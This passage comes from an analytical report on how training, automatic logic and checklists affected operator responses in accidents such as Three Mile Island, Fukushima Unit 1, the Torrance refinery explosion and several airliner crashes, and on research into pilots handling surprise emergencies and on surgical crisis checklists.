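If training could have changed the outcome, it would have been during the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and 12:32. Once the Granada transformer tripped, it was too late, because the last link to France disconnected 27 seconds later. Operators who had rehearsed the whole sequence might have treated reconnecting the reactors as the final step of damping, with a target for how much capacity to restore and by when. But this is easier to see in hindsight. The voltage was within limits, two oscillations had occurred in twenty minutes, and if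 a third had pulled the voltage down, the extra reactors would have made the drop worse.

The panel seems to have trusted equipment and rules more than drills. Its remedies for the root causes include automatic switching of reactors, generators that respond to voltage, and holding Spain to the 420 kV limit. It also recommends regular joint drills for grid companies and power producers, but lists them among its broader improvements.

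### Three Mile Island: the operators did what they had learned

At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling started automatically and the operators then cut it back. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. An indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

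About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started pumps that forced emergency water into the circuit. The operators were watching the *pressurizer*, a tank attached to the circuit that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. They had learned never to let it fill completely, because without the steam, a small change in temperature can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipes. The water level in the tank was now rising quickly, which in normal operation would mean the circuit had plenty of water.

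The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into the pressurizer and out through the valve, so the pressurizer filled while the reactor lost water. No instrument measured the water level above the fuel. Within about five minutes of the start of the accident, the operators had stopped one emergency pump and throttled the flow from another.

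More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped from the plant. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running in the early stages.

Of the four accidents, this is the one whose outcome training could most clearly have changed, because training helped cause the mistake. *Negative training* teaches a response that is harmful in the real situation. The operators had been taught to keep the pressurizer from filling, which was good advice for an intact circuit. Low pressure together with a rising pressurizer level indicated a leak, but nobody had programmed the training simulator to reproduce what the operators faced that morning.

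The cue was also known beforehand. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time to avoid damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions about when to leave the pumps running, but none reached Three Mile Island.

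Perrow's doubts about relying on remembered warnings matter less here. The operators needed a rule against reducing emergency cooling while the pressure was too low, whatever the pressurizer showed. They could have followed it without remembering Davis-Besse or diagnosing a stuck valve. The industry moved toward this approach when it later rewrote its emergency procedures.

### Fukushima Unit 1: valves that closed when the power failed

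At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, automatic logic reacted to a fault that probably did not exist. Unit 1 had two *isolation condensers*, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes submerged in a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back by gravity. The valves only had to be open.

The pipes passed outside the reactor's containment, so a break could have released radioactive steam. Designers therefore added sensors that closed the valves if they detected a break. They also made the detection circuit send a "close" signal if it lost its own power, because it could then no longer detect a break. Closing the valves is the safe choice if a pipe is leaking, but it is close to the worst one if the reactor has lost its other cooling, because it also shuts off the cooling these pipes provide.

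When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and both condensers started automatically. The operators stopped them after about ten minutes because the reactor was cooling faster than the 55°C per hour their procedures allowed, a limit that protects the metal of the reactor vessel from stress. They then used one condenser to control the temperature by repeatedly opening and closing a single valve. That valve was in the closed position when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, less than an hour after the earthquake.

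Unit 1 lost its batteries along with its main power. The detection circuit signaled the valves to close, and the indicator lights in the control room went out. The motors for the valves inside the containment ran on main power, which was failing at about the same time, so it was unclear how far those valves had moved.

At around 18:18, a few indicator lights came back and showed that two of the outer valves were closed. One of them was normally open, a sign that the automatic logic had acted. The operators opened both valves, but a few minutes later they closed one again because they feared that the condenser's tank had run out of water. They reopened it about three hours later. Meanwhile, the site's emergency centre and the company's headquarters in Tokyo assumed that the condenser was working. The fuel melted, and the next afternoon a hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building.

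The logic caused only part of this problem. The operators had stopped the cooling before the tsunami, for a good reason, and without power they could not restart it from the control room. The "close" signal made recovery harder by moving more valves, including some that nobody could reach.

The government committee that investigated the accident found that nobody on the shift had actually operated the condensers before that day. An operator or manager who knew how the valves respond to a loss of power would have assumed that Unit 1 had no cooling from the moment the batteries failed, and could have made it the first priority. This would have gained time, perhaps hours. It is much less certain that it would have saved the reactor, because later analyses suggest that the water had fallen to about the top of the fuel by the time the lights came back, and operators would still have needed power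 to open the valves. A drill could still have trained them to ask what position each valve takes when it loses power or its control signal.

### Torrance: a standby mode that relied on a worn valve

ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol. As a fallback, the controls could put the unit in a standby mode called Safe Park instead of shutting it down completely. The US Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how this mode led to an explosion on 18 February 2015.

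One side of the unit contains flammable hydrocarbon vapour and the other contains air. A hot powdered catalyst circulates between them. An electrostatic precipitator on the air side removes dust from the exhaust gas with electrically charged plates, and it produces sparks in normal use. If vapour crosses to the air side without burning on the way, the precipitator can ignite it.

In Safe Park, the oil feed and the main air blower stop, but a large vessel called the main column still holds hydrocarbons. ExxonMobil relied on two barriers to keep these hydrocarbons away from air. The first was a closed valve between the hydrocarbon side and the air side, where catalyst piled up and formed a plug. The second was steam, which flowed into the reactor to keep its pressure above that of the column. The precipitator stayed on because environmental rules required the refinery to remove dust from its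 exhaust.

On 16 February, the controls automatically put the unit into Safe Park after severe vibration in the expander, a machine driven by exhaust gas. The valve closed, but within minutes catalyst was leaking through it. Over six years, the abrasive powder had worn a gap of about 16 square inches, and the refinery's documents assumed only four to five years between overhauls. In routine tests, staff partly closed the valve to check that it moved, which did not show whether it would seal. The company's hazard review listed only a financial consequence if the valve eroded, because the reviewers considered normal operation and not standby. CSB points out that going into Safe Park does test the seal, but by the time the valve fails that test, the barrier is already lost.

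Steam was now the only barrier. Two days later, maintenance workers tried to fit a metal plate at an open joint near the expander, but steam was blowing out. A supervisor had the steam reduced to protect the workers. By 7:16 a.m., the main adjustable steam flow had dropped from about 20,000 pounds per hour to 7,500.

The reduced steam flow looked conservative. Managers were relying on a document from a similar repair in 2012 that allowed as little as 2,000 pounds per hour, and a flow of about 6,500 had caused no trouble then. But nobody had calculated the minimum safe flow. In 2012 the catalyst plug had held, and the pressure in the main column had been about half as high. A leaking heat exchanger had since raised it. With less steam, hydrocarbons flowed back from the column into the reactor and through the worn valve to the air side.

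A supervisor's personal gas alarm sounded at 8:07, but work continued. When several more alarms went off at about 8:40, operators evacuated the unit and raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds per hour. This was the right correction, but the vapour was already flowing to the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48. The detectors in the exhaust system didn't help because they measured only carbon monoxide. Engineers expected any escaping hydrocarbons to partly burn and produce carbon monoxide, but in Safe Park the unit was too cool for the vapour to burn.

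Four contract workers were injured while fleeing and sought first aid. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid but missed the tanks. CSB (2017) reported that the refinery ran at limited capacity for over a year, which cost Californian drivers an estimated $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices.

The automatic controls only put the unit into standby. Managers then chose to keep it there for two days, have the joint opened and approve the use of the old document. They knew restarting from Safe Park would be quicker than restarting after a full shutdown. They also believed a full shutdown might expose workers to greater hazards, which is a fair concern because staff rarely perform one. But they never compared those hazards with the risk of continuing with one barrier.

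It is unclear whether better-trained operators would have prevented the explosion, because at least two people noticed the problem. In notes from that morning, a manager asked whether the leaking valve invalidated the 2012 document. An operator who saw the figure of 2,000 pounds per hour asked his supervisor whether it shouldn't be "a lot higher than that", and was told that the engineers had looked at it. The emergency shutdown procedure also described the steam's purpose as a buffer between hydrocarbons and air.

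The staff had no limit at which such doubts would have required them to shut the unit down. ExxonMobil had written procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it, so an instructor had little to teach. CSB suggested monitoring the pressure difference between the reactor and the column and shutting down if it fell too low. It recommended that the company write procedures for every operating mode and train operators in any new ones. Training could also have taught supervisors to check the calculation behind a safeguard when an operator questioned it, and in this case they would have found that no calculation existed.

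The refinery's new owner later checked the steam barrier and the valve seal for its Safe Park procedures. According to CSB (2018), it also changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops. This should prevent sparks, though CSB had warned that ignition sources may persist for hours after a precipitator shuts down. The change also stops dust removal during standby, which ExxonMobil had avoided by keeping the precipitator running.

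## Does recognition training prepare crews for emergencies they do not expect?

The operators at Three Mile Island thought they recognised a danger they had learned about, a cooling circuit filling up with water, and acted on it within minutes, but the real danger was a different one. Recognition training is supposed to help operators identify dangers both quickly and correctly. The experiments described below, most of which tested airline pilots in simulators, suggest that pilots respond well to a practised emergency when they expect it and noticeably worse when the same emergency surprises them. It is less clear how far training can close this gap.

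### How experts recognise an emergency

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their hardest decisions, expecting to hear how they had weighed their options. Most said they hadn't compared any. They had recognized the kind of fire, and a workable action had come to mind with it. Klein called his account of this the *recognition-primed decision model*.

In the model, an expert who recognises a situation as typical immediately knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action, then adjusts or drops it if they foresee a problem. Experts therefore consider options one at a time and take the first that seems good enough, which is much faster than ranking a list of them.

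In a rare emergency, the most useful part of recognition is the expectation about what should happen next, because it lets the expert notice a wrong match. In Klein's best-known example, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had recognised only that it was not behaving like a kitchen fire. Leaving was a sensible response to most of the things that might have been wrong, but an airline crew has no equivalent option.

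In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting the errors of intuition, set out two conditions for trusting intuitive judgments. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt feedback. Rare cascades, almost by definition, don't allow that practice. Routine feedback can even mislead crews, as the many harmless computer resets before AirAsia 8501 probably did.

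### Shutting down the wrong engine

Pilots of twin-engined aircraft rehearse engine failure more than almost any other emergency, but they can still misidentify which engine has failed. Failures on the left and right set off much the same alarms, and the drill is the same except for which engine the crew shuts down. *Emergencies and Abnormal Situations*, a set of NASA symposium slides, lists a perfect engine shutdown drill carried out on the wrong engine among human performance problems.

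On 4 February 2015 a TransAsia ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, took off from Taipei with 58 people on board. Less than a minute later, a faulty electrical connection caused the automatic system to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so that they produced no thrust. The cockpit display showed that the problem was with engine 2, on the right. Within seconds the captain said he would pull back the throttle of engine 1. The first officer asked him to wait and cross-check, but the captain reduced power on the healthy left engine, then shut it down. He realised his mistake only seconds before the aircraft hit the Keelung River, and 43 people died.

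The captain had correctly identified the kind of emergency and knew the remedy. However, his instructors had recorded weaknesses in how he handled engine failures at take-off, so the accident is poor evidence of what a well-trained pilot would do.

The 1989 crash at Kegworth in England is more worrying in this respect, because the crew checked their diagnosis and the check appeared to confirm it. A fan blade had broken in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400. The pilots felt heavy vibration, smelled smoke, decided that the right engine was at fault and throttled it back. They had also disconnected the automatic throttle, which reduced the fuel flow to the damaged left engine, so it ran more smoothly for a while and the smoke and vibration subsided. They shut down the right engine. When they demanded more power from the left one on the approach, it failed, and 47 of the 126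 people on board died.

Klein's check works only if a wrong diagnosis would produce something the crew did not expect. The Kegworth crew expected the symptoms to ease if they had chosen the correct engine, but the symptoms could also ease for other reasons. They needed a cue that would look different if the other engine were at fault. The aircraft had a separate vibration gauge for each engine that provided this cue, but the gauges were small and pilots had learned from older aircraft not to trust them.

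Press reports have linked a third accident to the same mistake. On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. In their preliminary report of January 2025, investigators confirmed that both engines had taken in birds and that both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, but they did not say that the crew had shut down the wrong engine. In July 2025, news outlets reported that investigators had told the victims' families that the crew shut down the less damaged engine. The families objected, and the investigators withheld their planned public statement. Trainers would need an official finding that confirms the mistake before they could use the accident as a training case.

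Airlines have a partial remedy that does not depend on better recognition. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, the industry learned decades ago that pilots make mistakes when they reach for throttles and fuel levers during an engine failure at take-off. The standard practice is to only control the aircraft until it reaches a safe height, and then to work methodically before moving any lever. This suits engine failures because they seldom require an immediate shutdown. On the TransAsia aircraft, the automatic system had already feathered the propeller, which was the urgent step. But waiting would have been a poor response to the 737 MAX fault, which became harder to correct the longer it continued.

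### What surprise does to a practised skill

Pilots usually know before a training session which emergencies they will face. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams suspected that pilots therefore got little practice in recognising emergencies, though plenty in responding to them. In an experiment published in 2013, they gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots three events from the standard syllabus: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both as training presents them and in less predictable circumstances.

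The pilots responded appropriately and almost uniformly when the events came in the familiar form. Their responses to unexpected events were slower, less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. Casner and his colleagues concluded that the pilots had memorised skills that were partly tied to the training situation. The sample was small and came from one type of aircraft, but the participants were working airline pilots who had repeatedly qualified in handling these emergencies.

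A larger group did no better with a stall. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, mainly compared ways to simulate a stalled Boeing 737, but it also tested 45 airline pilots qualified on the 737 with an unexpected stall. The researchers first briefed the pilots on the recovery procedure, which begins with disconnecting the autopilot and pushing the nose down until the stall warning stops. They then asked the pilots to fly an approach to Washington's Reagan airport, supposedly to get used to the simulator. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind built up to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

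Ten of the 45 pilots followed the whole procedure correctly, and 19 kept the nose down until the warning stopped. The average altitude loss varied with the stall model but was at least 600 feet, and one pilot lost nearly 1,700 of the roughly 1,950 feet available. Another repeatedly said "get the nose down" during the recovery without doing it. He told the researchers afterwards that he had known what to do and could not explain why he had been unable to make himself do it. When the pilots later practised stalls they knew were coming, the average pilot reached the desired standard.

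Schroeder and colleagues used strict criteria and an extremely severe gust, and they did not have the pilots fly the same stall with a warning. Some of the poor performance may therefore come from the difficulty of the event rather than the surprise. Many of the pilots had also spent years practising an older recovery technique.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated these explanations by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once announced and once not. Half had the unannounced stall first. All of them had just practised recovering from eight different upsets, so they knew the procedure. The researchers misled them by saying that the next part of the session would be about motion illusions. They then asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and started the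 stall while he was looking away from the instruments.

The researchers scored four parts of the recovery: disengaging the automatic throttle early, pushing the nose down before levelling the wings, not pulling up again too soon, and using the pitch trim. In the surprise stall, 14 pilots met fewer of these criteria than in the announced one, and five of them met three fewer. The other six did equally well both times. Surprise affected procedure more than outcome, since every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height. The sickness question probably contributed to the lower scores too, because a pilot looking at a card reacts late whether or not he expects a stall. Several pilots thought it was a realistic distraction, though.

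Surprise and startle are different, and an instructor can easily produce one without the other. *Surprise* is a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, and they overcome it by finding a new explanation. *Startle* is a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a loud bang. In the 2017 experiment, the unannounced stall produced more of both, mainly surprise, but the pilots did not report significantly more anxiety. The threat of a real crash would presumably make them more anxious. In a newer simulator experiment, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, stronger startle was associated with slower reactions to a separate listening task. Startled crews may therefore have less attention for working out what surprised them.

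### Does unpredictable practice help?

If predictable training produces narrow skills, making it less predictable might broaden them. Researchers in the Netherlands tested this in 2018 with 20 airline pilots and a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was unfamiliar to most of them. All the pilots flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in the air, with either a failed engine or a failed rudder.

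Ten pilots had predictable training, in which they knew what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each failure several times before moving on. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and got an explanation after their first attempt at each failure.

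The test combined faults that the pilots had practised separately. The right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. Power from the healthy left engine tended to turn and roll the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the pilot could not counter this with the control surfaces. To land safely, the pilot had to keep the speed up or use little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group added power when they started to lose control of the roll. Adding power is the usual remedy for low speed, but here it took away what little control they had left. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to a case where the standard fallback does harm.

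The pilots whose training was unpredictable took longer to identify failures during practice. An airline that judged its courses by how smoothly trainees performed in them would probably have chosen the predictable course, even though it was worse.

The benefit did not extend to an unrelated fault. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and both groups took around two minutes on average to identify the problem, with no significant difference between them. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise similar, but it also suggests that the training improved the pilots' understanding of uneven thrust and not their general ability to deal with surprises. With only ten pilots in each group, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also moved three pilots between groups to balance experience,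 and they tested everyone shortly after practice.

This result is still encouraging for someone planning a course on cascading failures, because instructors can vary the faults around one mechanism, such as what else a power supply feeds or how much margin a correction uses up. But it gives no reason to expect that practice with one mechanism will help with another.

Some recent research has focused on how pilots react. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes an experiment that exposed student pilots to three kinds of false satellite navigation signal and examined their reaction times, coping strategies and biases. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) aimed to identify the events that pilots find most unexpected and the strategies they use, and to recommend improvements in training. Such work can help instructors choose scenarios, but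 neither project was designed to compare forms of training, so the 2018 experiment needs a larger replication before anyone relies on the size of its effect.

### When practice makes the response worse

At Three Mile Island, negative training came from a rule that was sound in normal operation, but it can also come from the simulator. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, flew into the wake of a Boeing 747 shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from one side to the other several times, which loaded the tail fin beyond its strength. The fin broke off, and the crash killed 265 people, five of them on the ground.

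The US National Transportation Safety Board judged the rudder movements unnecessary and excessive. It named the sensitivity of the A300's rudder controls and the airline's course on recovering from upsets as contributing factors. In one of the course's simulator exercises, a wake rolled the aircraft steeply, and the simulator briefly suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls to let the roll develop. The instructors reasonably wanted to get the aircraft into an attitude from which the pilot could practise recovering. But a pilot could conclude that a wake might roll a large airliner almost onto its back and that normal control movements would do little to stop it. The Board considered such a roll unlikely in an aircraft the size of an A300.

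It is usually hard to show that a particular exercise caused a particular mistake, but in this case there is some testimony. A captain who had flown with the first officer years earlier recalled him using the rudder aggressively in a wake and giving the airline's course as his reason.

The old stall drill was more widespread. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, describes it in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*. Simulators of the time could not reproduce a full stall, so airlines trained pilots to respond to the stall warning. To pass, a pilot had to recover without losing height, which meant adding power and handling the nose carefully. This can work before the wing has stalled, but in a full stall the pilot has to lower the nose and accept losing height.

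Cox assumed that everybody knew the difference until 1996, when an Airborne Express DC-8 stalled during a test flight over Virginia and crashed, killing all six people aboard. A senior manager had insisted on using power to recover from stalls, and the company's simulator made this appear to work. In 2009, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 repeatedly pulled back on the controls as his aircraft stalled near Buffalo, and 50 people died. Cox thinks this was consistent with the goal the captain had learned, which was to stay level.

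The Safety Board considered the captain's inputs in the Colgan accident inconsistent with his training and attributed them to startle and confusion, although it also criticised stall training that stopped at the warning. Startle and training may both have contributed, because a startled pilot may fall back on a habit that practice has reinforced, even if it is not the complete procedure.

After the accident, the FAA told airlines to prioritize lowering the nose over preserving height, and it later required training in full stalls. Cox thinks the changes worked. He counts 20 stall accidents among large jets and turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008, and none caused by an airline pilot mismanaging a stall since 2009. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for full-stall training, because that requirement took effect only in March 2019, after much of the improvement.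 Other things also changed, including the flying experience that new first officers needed. The change of priority in 2012 may have mattered more than the later full-stall training.

Better stall training also creates a risk of negative training, because pilots practising recovery from a full stall may have to fly past warnings that should normally prompt an immediate response. Schroeder and colleagues switched the warning off during deliberate stall entries so that pilots would not learn to ignore it. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises*, Landman, Mol and colleagues tested 40 airline pilots at TNO, a Dutch research institute, to see whether the concern is justified.

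Half of the pilots slowed the simulated aircraft themselves and flew past the warnings before recovering. For the other half, the researchers froze the simulation when the pilot had to act, gave the pilot time to study the instruments, and then restarted the simulation. All the pilots then faced a surprise stall.

Pilots who had trained by flying past the warnings were not measurably slower to respond than those who had trained from a frozen start, averaging 2.36 seconds compared with 2.49. They pushed the nose down somewhat less forcefully, which could mean either better control or hesitation. They also reported more time pressure in the surprise stall than in an announced stall before training, while the other group did not. According to the abstract of *Negative transfer of training*, a longer report on the experiment, this may point to a hazard in letting pilots practice stalls at their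 own pace, because they cannot control the pace of a real one.

The pilots also judged whether each of six situations was a stall, with the speed display covered. One was the shaking that can occur when an aircraft flies too fast, which resembles the shaking before a stall. Four of the 20 pilots who had trained from a frozen start called it a stall, but none of the pilots who had watched stalls develop did. Confusing the two is dangerous because the remedy for a stall makes excessive speed worse.

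This is a useful hint about how to teach people to tell similar faults apart. A frozen display shows the final symptoms but not the order in which they appeared, and that order may distinguish the faults. However, the overall difference in recognition was not statistically significant, and Landman and colleagues call the study explorative because they made many comparisons without correcting for them. They recommend using both kinds of exercise, which seems reasonable when one gives practice in noticing and the other in acting immediately.

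### How quickly skills fade

Crews may forget what they learned in training before an emergency occurs. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 53 articles on skill retention, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, a large drop. People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones. The figure averages over very different tasks, so an airline can't use it to calculate how long a pilot can safely go between stall exercises.

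In 2014, Casner and colleagues found a similar split among 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks. Bainbridge's concern that unused manual skills fade therefore seems only half right for these pilots. Their manual skills held up better than their cognitive skills, which are the ones crews mostly need to recognise a cascade.

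People may also fail to notice what they have forgotten. Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, cite a survey of pilots who had learned upset recovery in a specially modified Learjet. The pilots thought the course had greatly improved their ability to recover, but most could not recall various details of the techniques. They might still have performed well, since flying a recovery and describing it are different skills. But an organisation that only asks its staff whether they feel prepared may keep getting reassuring answers after their skills have faded.

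Regulators require regular practice. In the United States, airline captains generally have a simulator check or training session every six months, and first officers have one every year. European airline pilots have a proficiency check every six months. American reactor operators follow a requalification programme that lasts at most two years, with an operating test every year and a written examination in each cycle. Their employers often train crews well beyond this, for about one week in every five or six.

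These intervals measure how often a person trains, and a particular emergency may come up less often than that. Under European guidance, airlines spread the major system failures over three years, so a pilot might practise a given failure only once in that time. Some simulator time also goes to emergencies that pilots already handle well. Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots routinely rehearse engine failures, fires and depressurisation, while recent accidents have tended to involve highly unusual events that surprised or overwhelmed the crew. But engine failures could be rare in the accident record partly because pilots practise them so much, and cutting that practice to make room for unusual events would risk weakening those skills.

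Short, frequent recognition exercises may use limited training time better than a full simulator session every few years, because the cognitive part of the skill seems to fade first. None of the experiments above compared the two approaches directly.

### From the simulator to a real emergency

*Transfer* is the use of a skill outside the setting in which someone learned it. A pilot who recovers from a stall ten minutes after practising one in the same simulator has shown that they remember the lesson, but not that they can transfer it. The table shows how the main experiments differ in testing for transfer.

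| Experiment | Participants | Surprise event? | Setting and timing of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues, 2013 | 18 airline pilots | Yes, compared with familiar versions | Simulator, drawing on the pilots' regular airline training |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 45 airline pilots | Yes | Simulator, after a briefing and before stall practice |
| *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* | 20 airline pilots | Yes, compared with an announced stall | Same simulator and same session as the practice |
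| Dutch experiment on unpredictable training, 2018 | 20 airline pilots | Yes | Same simulator, shortly after practice |
| Landman and colleagues | 40 airline pilots | Yes | Same simulator, immediately after practice |
| Rogers and colleagues | About 50 student pilots in the second phase | No, the pilots knew an upset was coming | Real aircraft, after desktop simulator training |

The experiment in real aircraft is the most informative about transfer. Rogers and colleagues gave student pilots ten hours in the classroom and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, then had them fly with a safety pilot. Each student closed their eyes while the safety pilot put the aircraft into an extreme attitude, such as upside down with the nose low. The student then had to recover. Other students took the same flight test without the training.

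In the first phase, the trained students handled the controls better in several ways but lost no less height, the result that mattered most. The researchers decided that some of their teaching was at fault. For example, they had told students to level the wings before pulling out of a dive, although rolling and pulling at the same time can lose less height. They changed the course and repeated the experiment with new students and a different aircraft. This time the trained students lost less height on average in all four upsets. The difference was statistically significant in two: a nose-low dive (about 565 feet against 728) and a nose-low inverted one (about 949 against 1,069). The safety pilots had lost as little as 220 and 350 feet in the same maneuvers.

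Training in a cheap simulator can transfer to a real aircraft, but the gain was modest, and the program taught at least one habit that did not suit the real aircraft. To recover from a stall during a tight pull-out, students had to release almost all the load on the wings in the simulator, but only had to ease the stick forward slightly in the aircraft. The researchers could correct their teaching only because they had tested it in flight. Control room crews who train on a simulated reactor cannot test their training in a real accident.

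Earlier research summarised by Rogers and colleagues had mixed results. In one experiment, five groups of airline pilots with different amounts of upset training or aerobatic experience recovered from eight upsets in the modified Learjet, and the groups' performance did not differ significantly. In another, pilots improved after a course in the same aircraft. In a third, desktop practice made no significant difference to participants' aerobatic flying once everyone had also had five hours of instruction in the air.

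*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (NASA, 2005) compared pilots' reports of real emergencies that resembled the textbook version with reports of those that did not, and found that crews handled the textbook ones far better. This fits the simulator results but does not isolate the effect of training, because emergencies that depart from the textbook are often harder in themselves and pilots choose which events to report.

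A direct trial of whether recognition training prevents accidents is hardly possible because fatal accidents are so rare. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* reports a recent rate of 0.14 per million flights, or about one in seven million. Even a large airline could train half its pilots in a new way and wait decades without seeing a difference in accidents. Researchers therefore have to rely on simulators, minor incidents and, where it is safe, real equipment.

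In most of the surprise tests above, the standard procedure was correct, and the pilots only had to recognise when to use it and carry it out. When the fallback is harmful, a crew has to recognise the fault, remember the usual response and then notice a reason not to use it, or to take another step first. Instructors can make this easier by presenting two similar faults that need opposite responses, without saying which one is coming, and by repeating the exercise after a few months. The evidence on varied practice and on forgetting makes this approach reasonable, but the experiments on pilots have not yet shown that crews trained this way would hold back in a real emergency, or that they would still act quickly when the usual response was right.

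## What do emergency checklists do well, and where do they fail?

A written checklist gives a crew the steps they never memorized in training or have forgotten in their surprise. Checklists work well for the emergencies their writers had in mind, but less well when the crew has less time than the writers expected or when several systems fail at once. A step that is right in one situation can switch off something the crew needs in another.

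### How an emergency checklist works

The pilots' handbook in US Airways Airbus A320s had a checklist for losing both engines, which NTSB (2025) describes step by step. This checklist has most of the parts that emergency checklists share.

A checklist starts with an *entry condition*, the situation in which the crew should use it. Any steps the crew must do from memory come next. An A320 normally detects a fault and displays the procedure on a cockpit screen. For six emergencies, including the loss of both engines, pilots had to use the paper handbook instead, and its back cover listed them with page numbers.

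The remaining steps are mostly *read-and-do*, meaning one pilot reads a step, carries it out and moves to the next while the other flies. With routine checklists, one crew member usually reads out each item and another verifies that it has been done, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

*Branches* send the crew to different steps depending on the situation. In this checklist, the first branch depended on whether the aircraft still had fuel. If it did, the crew were to set the controls for a restart. If neither engine had relit after 30 seconds, they were to switch both off, wait another 30 seconds and switch them on again. Other steps applied only below a certain altitude.

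Finally, an *exit* specifies when the crew should stop or where they should go next. After the restart attempts, the pilots moved to a second part, which covered flying on with or without a restarted engine, and then, if necessary, to a third part on landing without power. A crew that does not reach an exit can keep working on a problem they cannot solve.

### Fewer missed steps in simulated crises

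The strongest trial of emergency checklists comes from surgery. Cardiac arrest and massive bleeding during operations are common in a large hospital but rare for each clinician, much as emergencies are for an airline crew. Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues tested 17 operating-room teams from three institutions (*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, 2013). The teams faced 106 simulated crises, half with a set of checklists and half from memory (HealthDay, *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*). The researchers randomly chose which crises each team would manage with the checklists, so they could compare each team's performance with and without them.

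The teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. AHRQ (2013), the US agency that funded the trial, summarised this as a reduction of nearly 75% in the chance of missing a critical step. Every team did better with the checklists.

This effect is large and hard to attribute to differences in team skill. It is good evidence that checklists help teams remember steps. But the trial measured whether teams performed the recommended steps in a crisis for which a checklist existed. It did not test what happens when a team opens the wrong list, or when a step on the right list would harm that particular patient, so it provides little evidence about the rare cases in which the standard response is harmful.

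Checklists also improved performance in smaller simulations. According to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a checklist raised the number of key items staff performed in a simulated intensive care unit from seven to nine. On a simulated surgical ward, a similar aid reduced the share of critical steps staff missed from 33% to 10%.

Evidence from real emergencies is much thinner. Routine checklists, which surgical teams use before and after planned operations, are associated with fewer deaths and complications in several countries. Cardiac arrests can't be scheduled, so researchers have mostly studied crisis checklists in simulators. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* is a plan to follow teams in a working emergency department. Researchers are also still improving the format. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist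 Adherence* describes a simulator comparison of paper checklists, checklists displayed in a headset, and no checklist. Clinicians who have used emergency manuals in real crises have often described them as helpful, but people who found a manual useful are probably more likely to talk about it, and their accounts have no comparison group.

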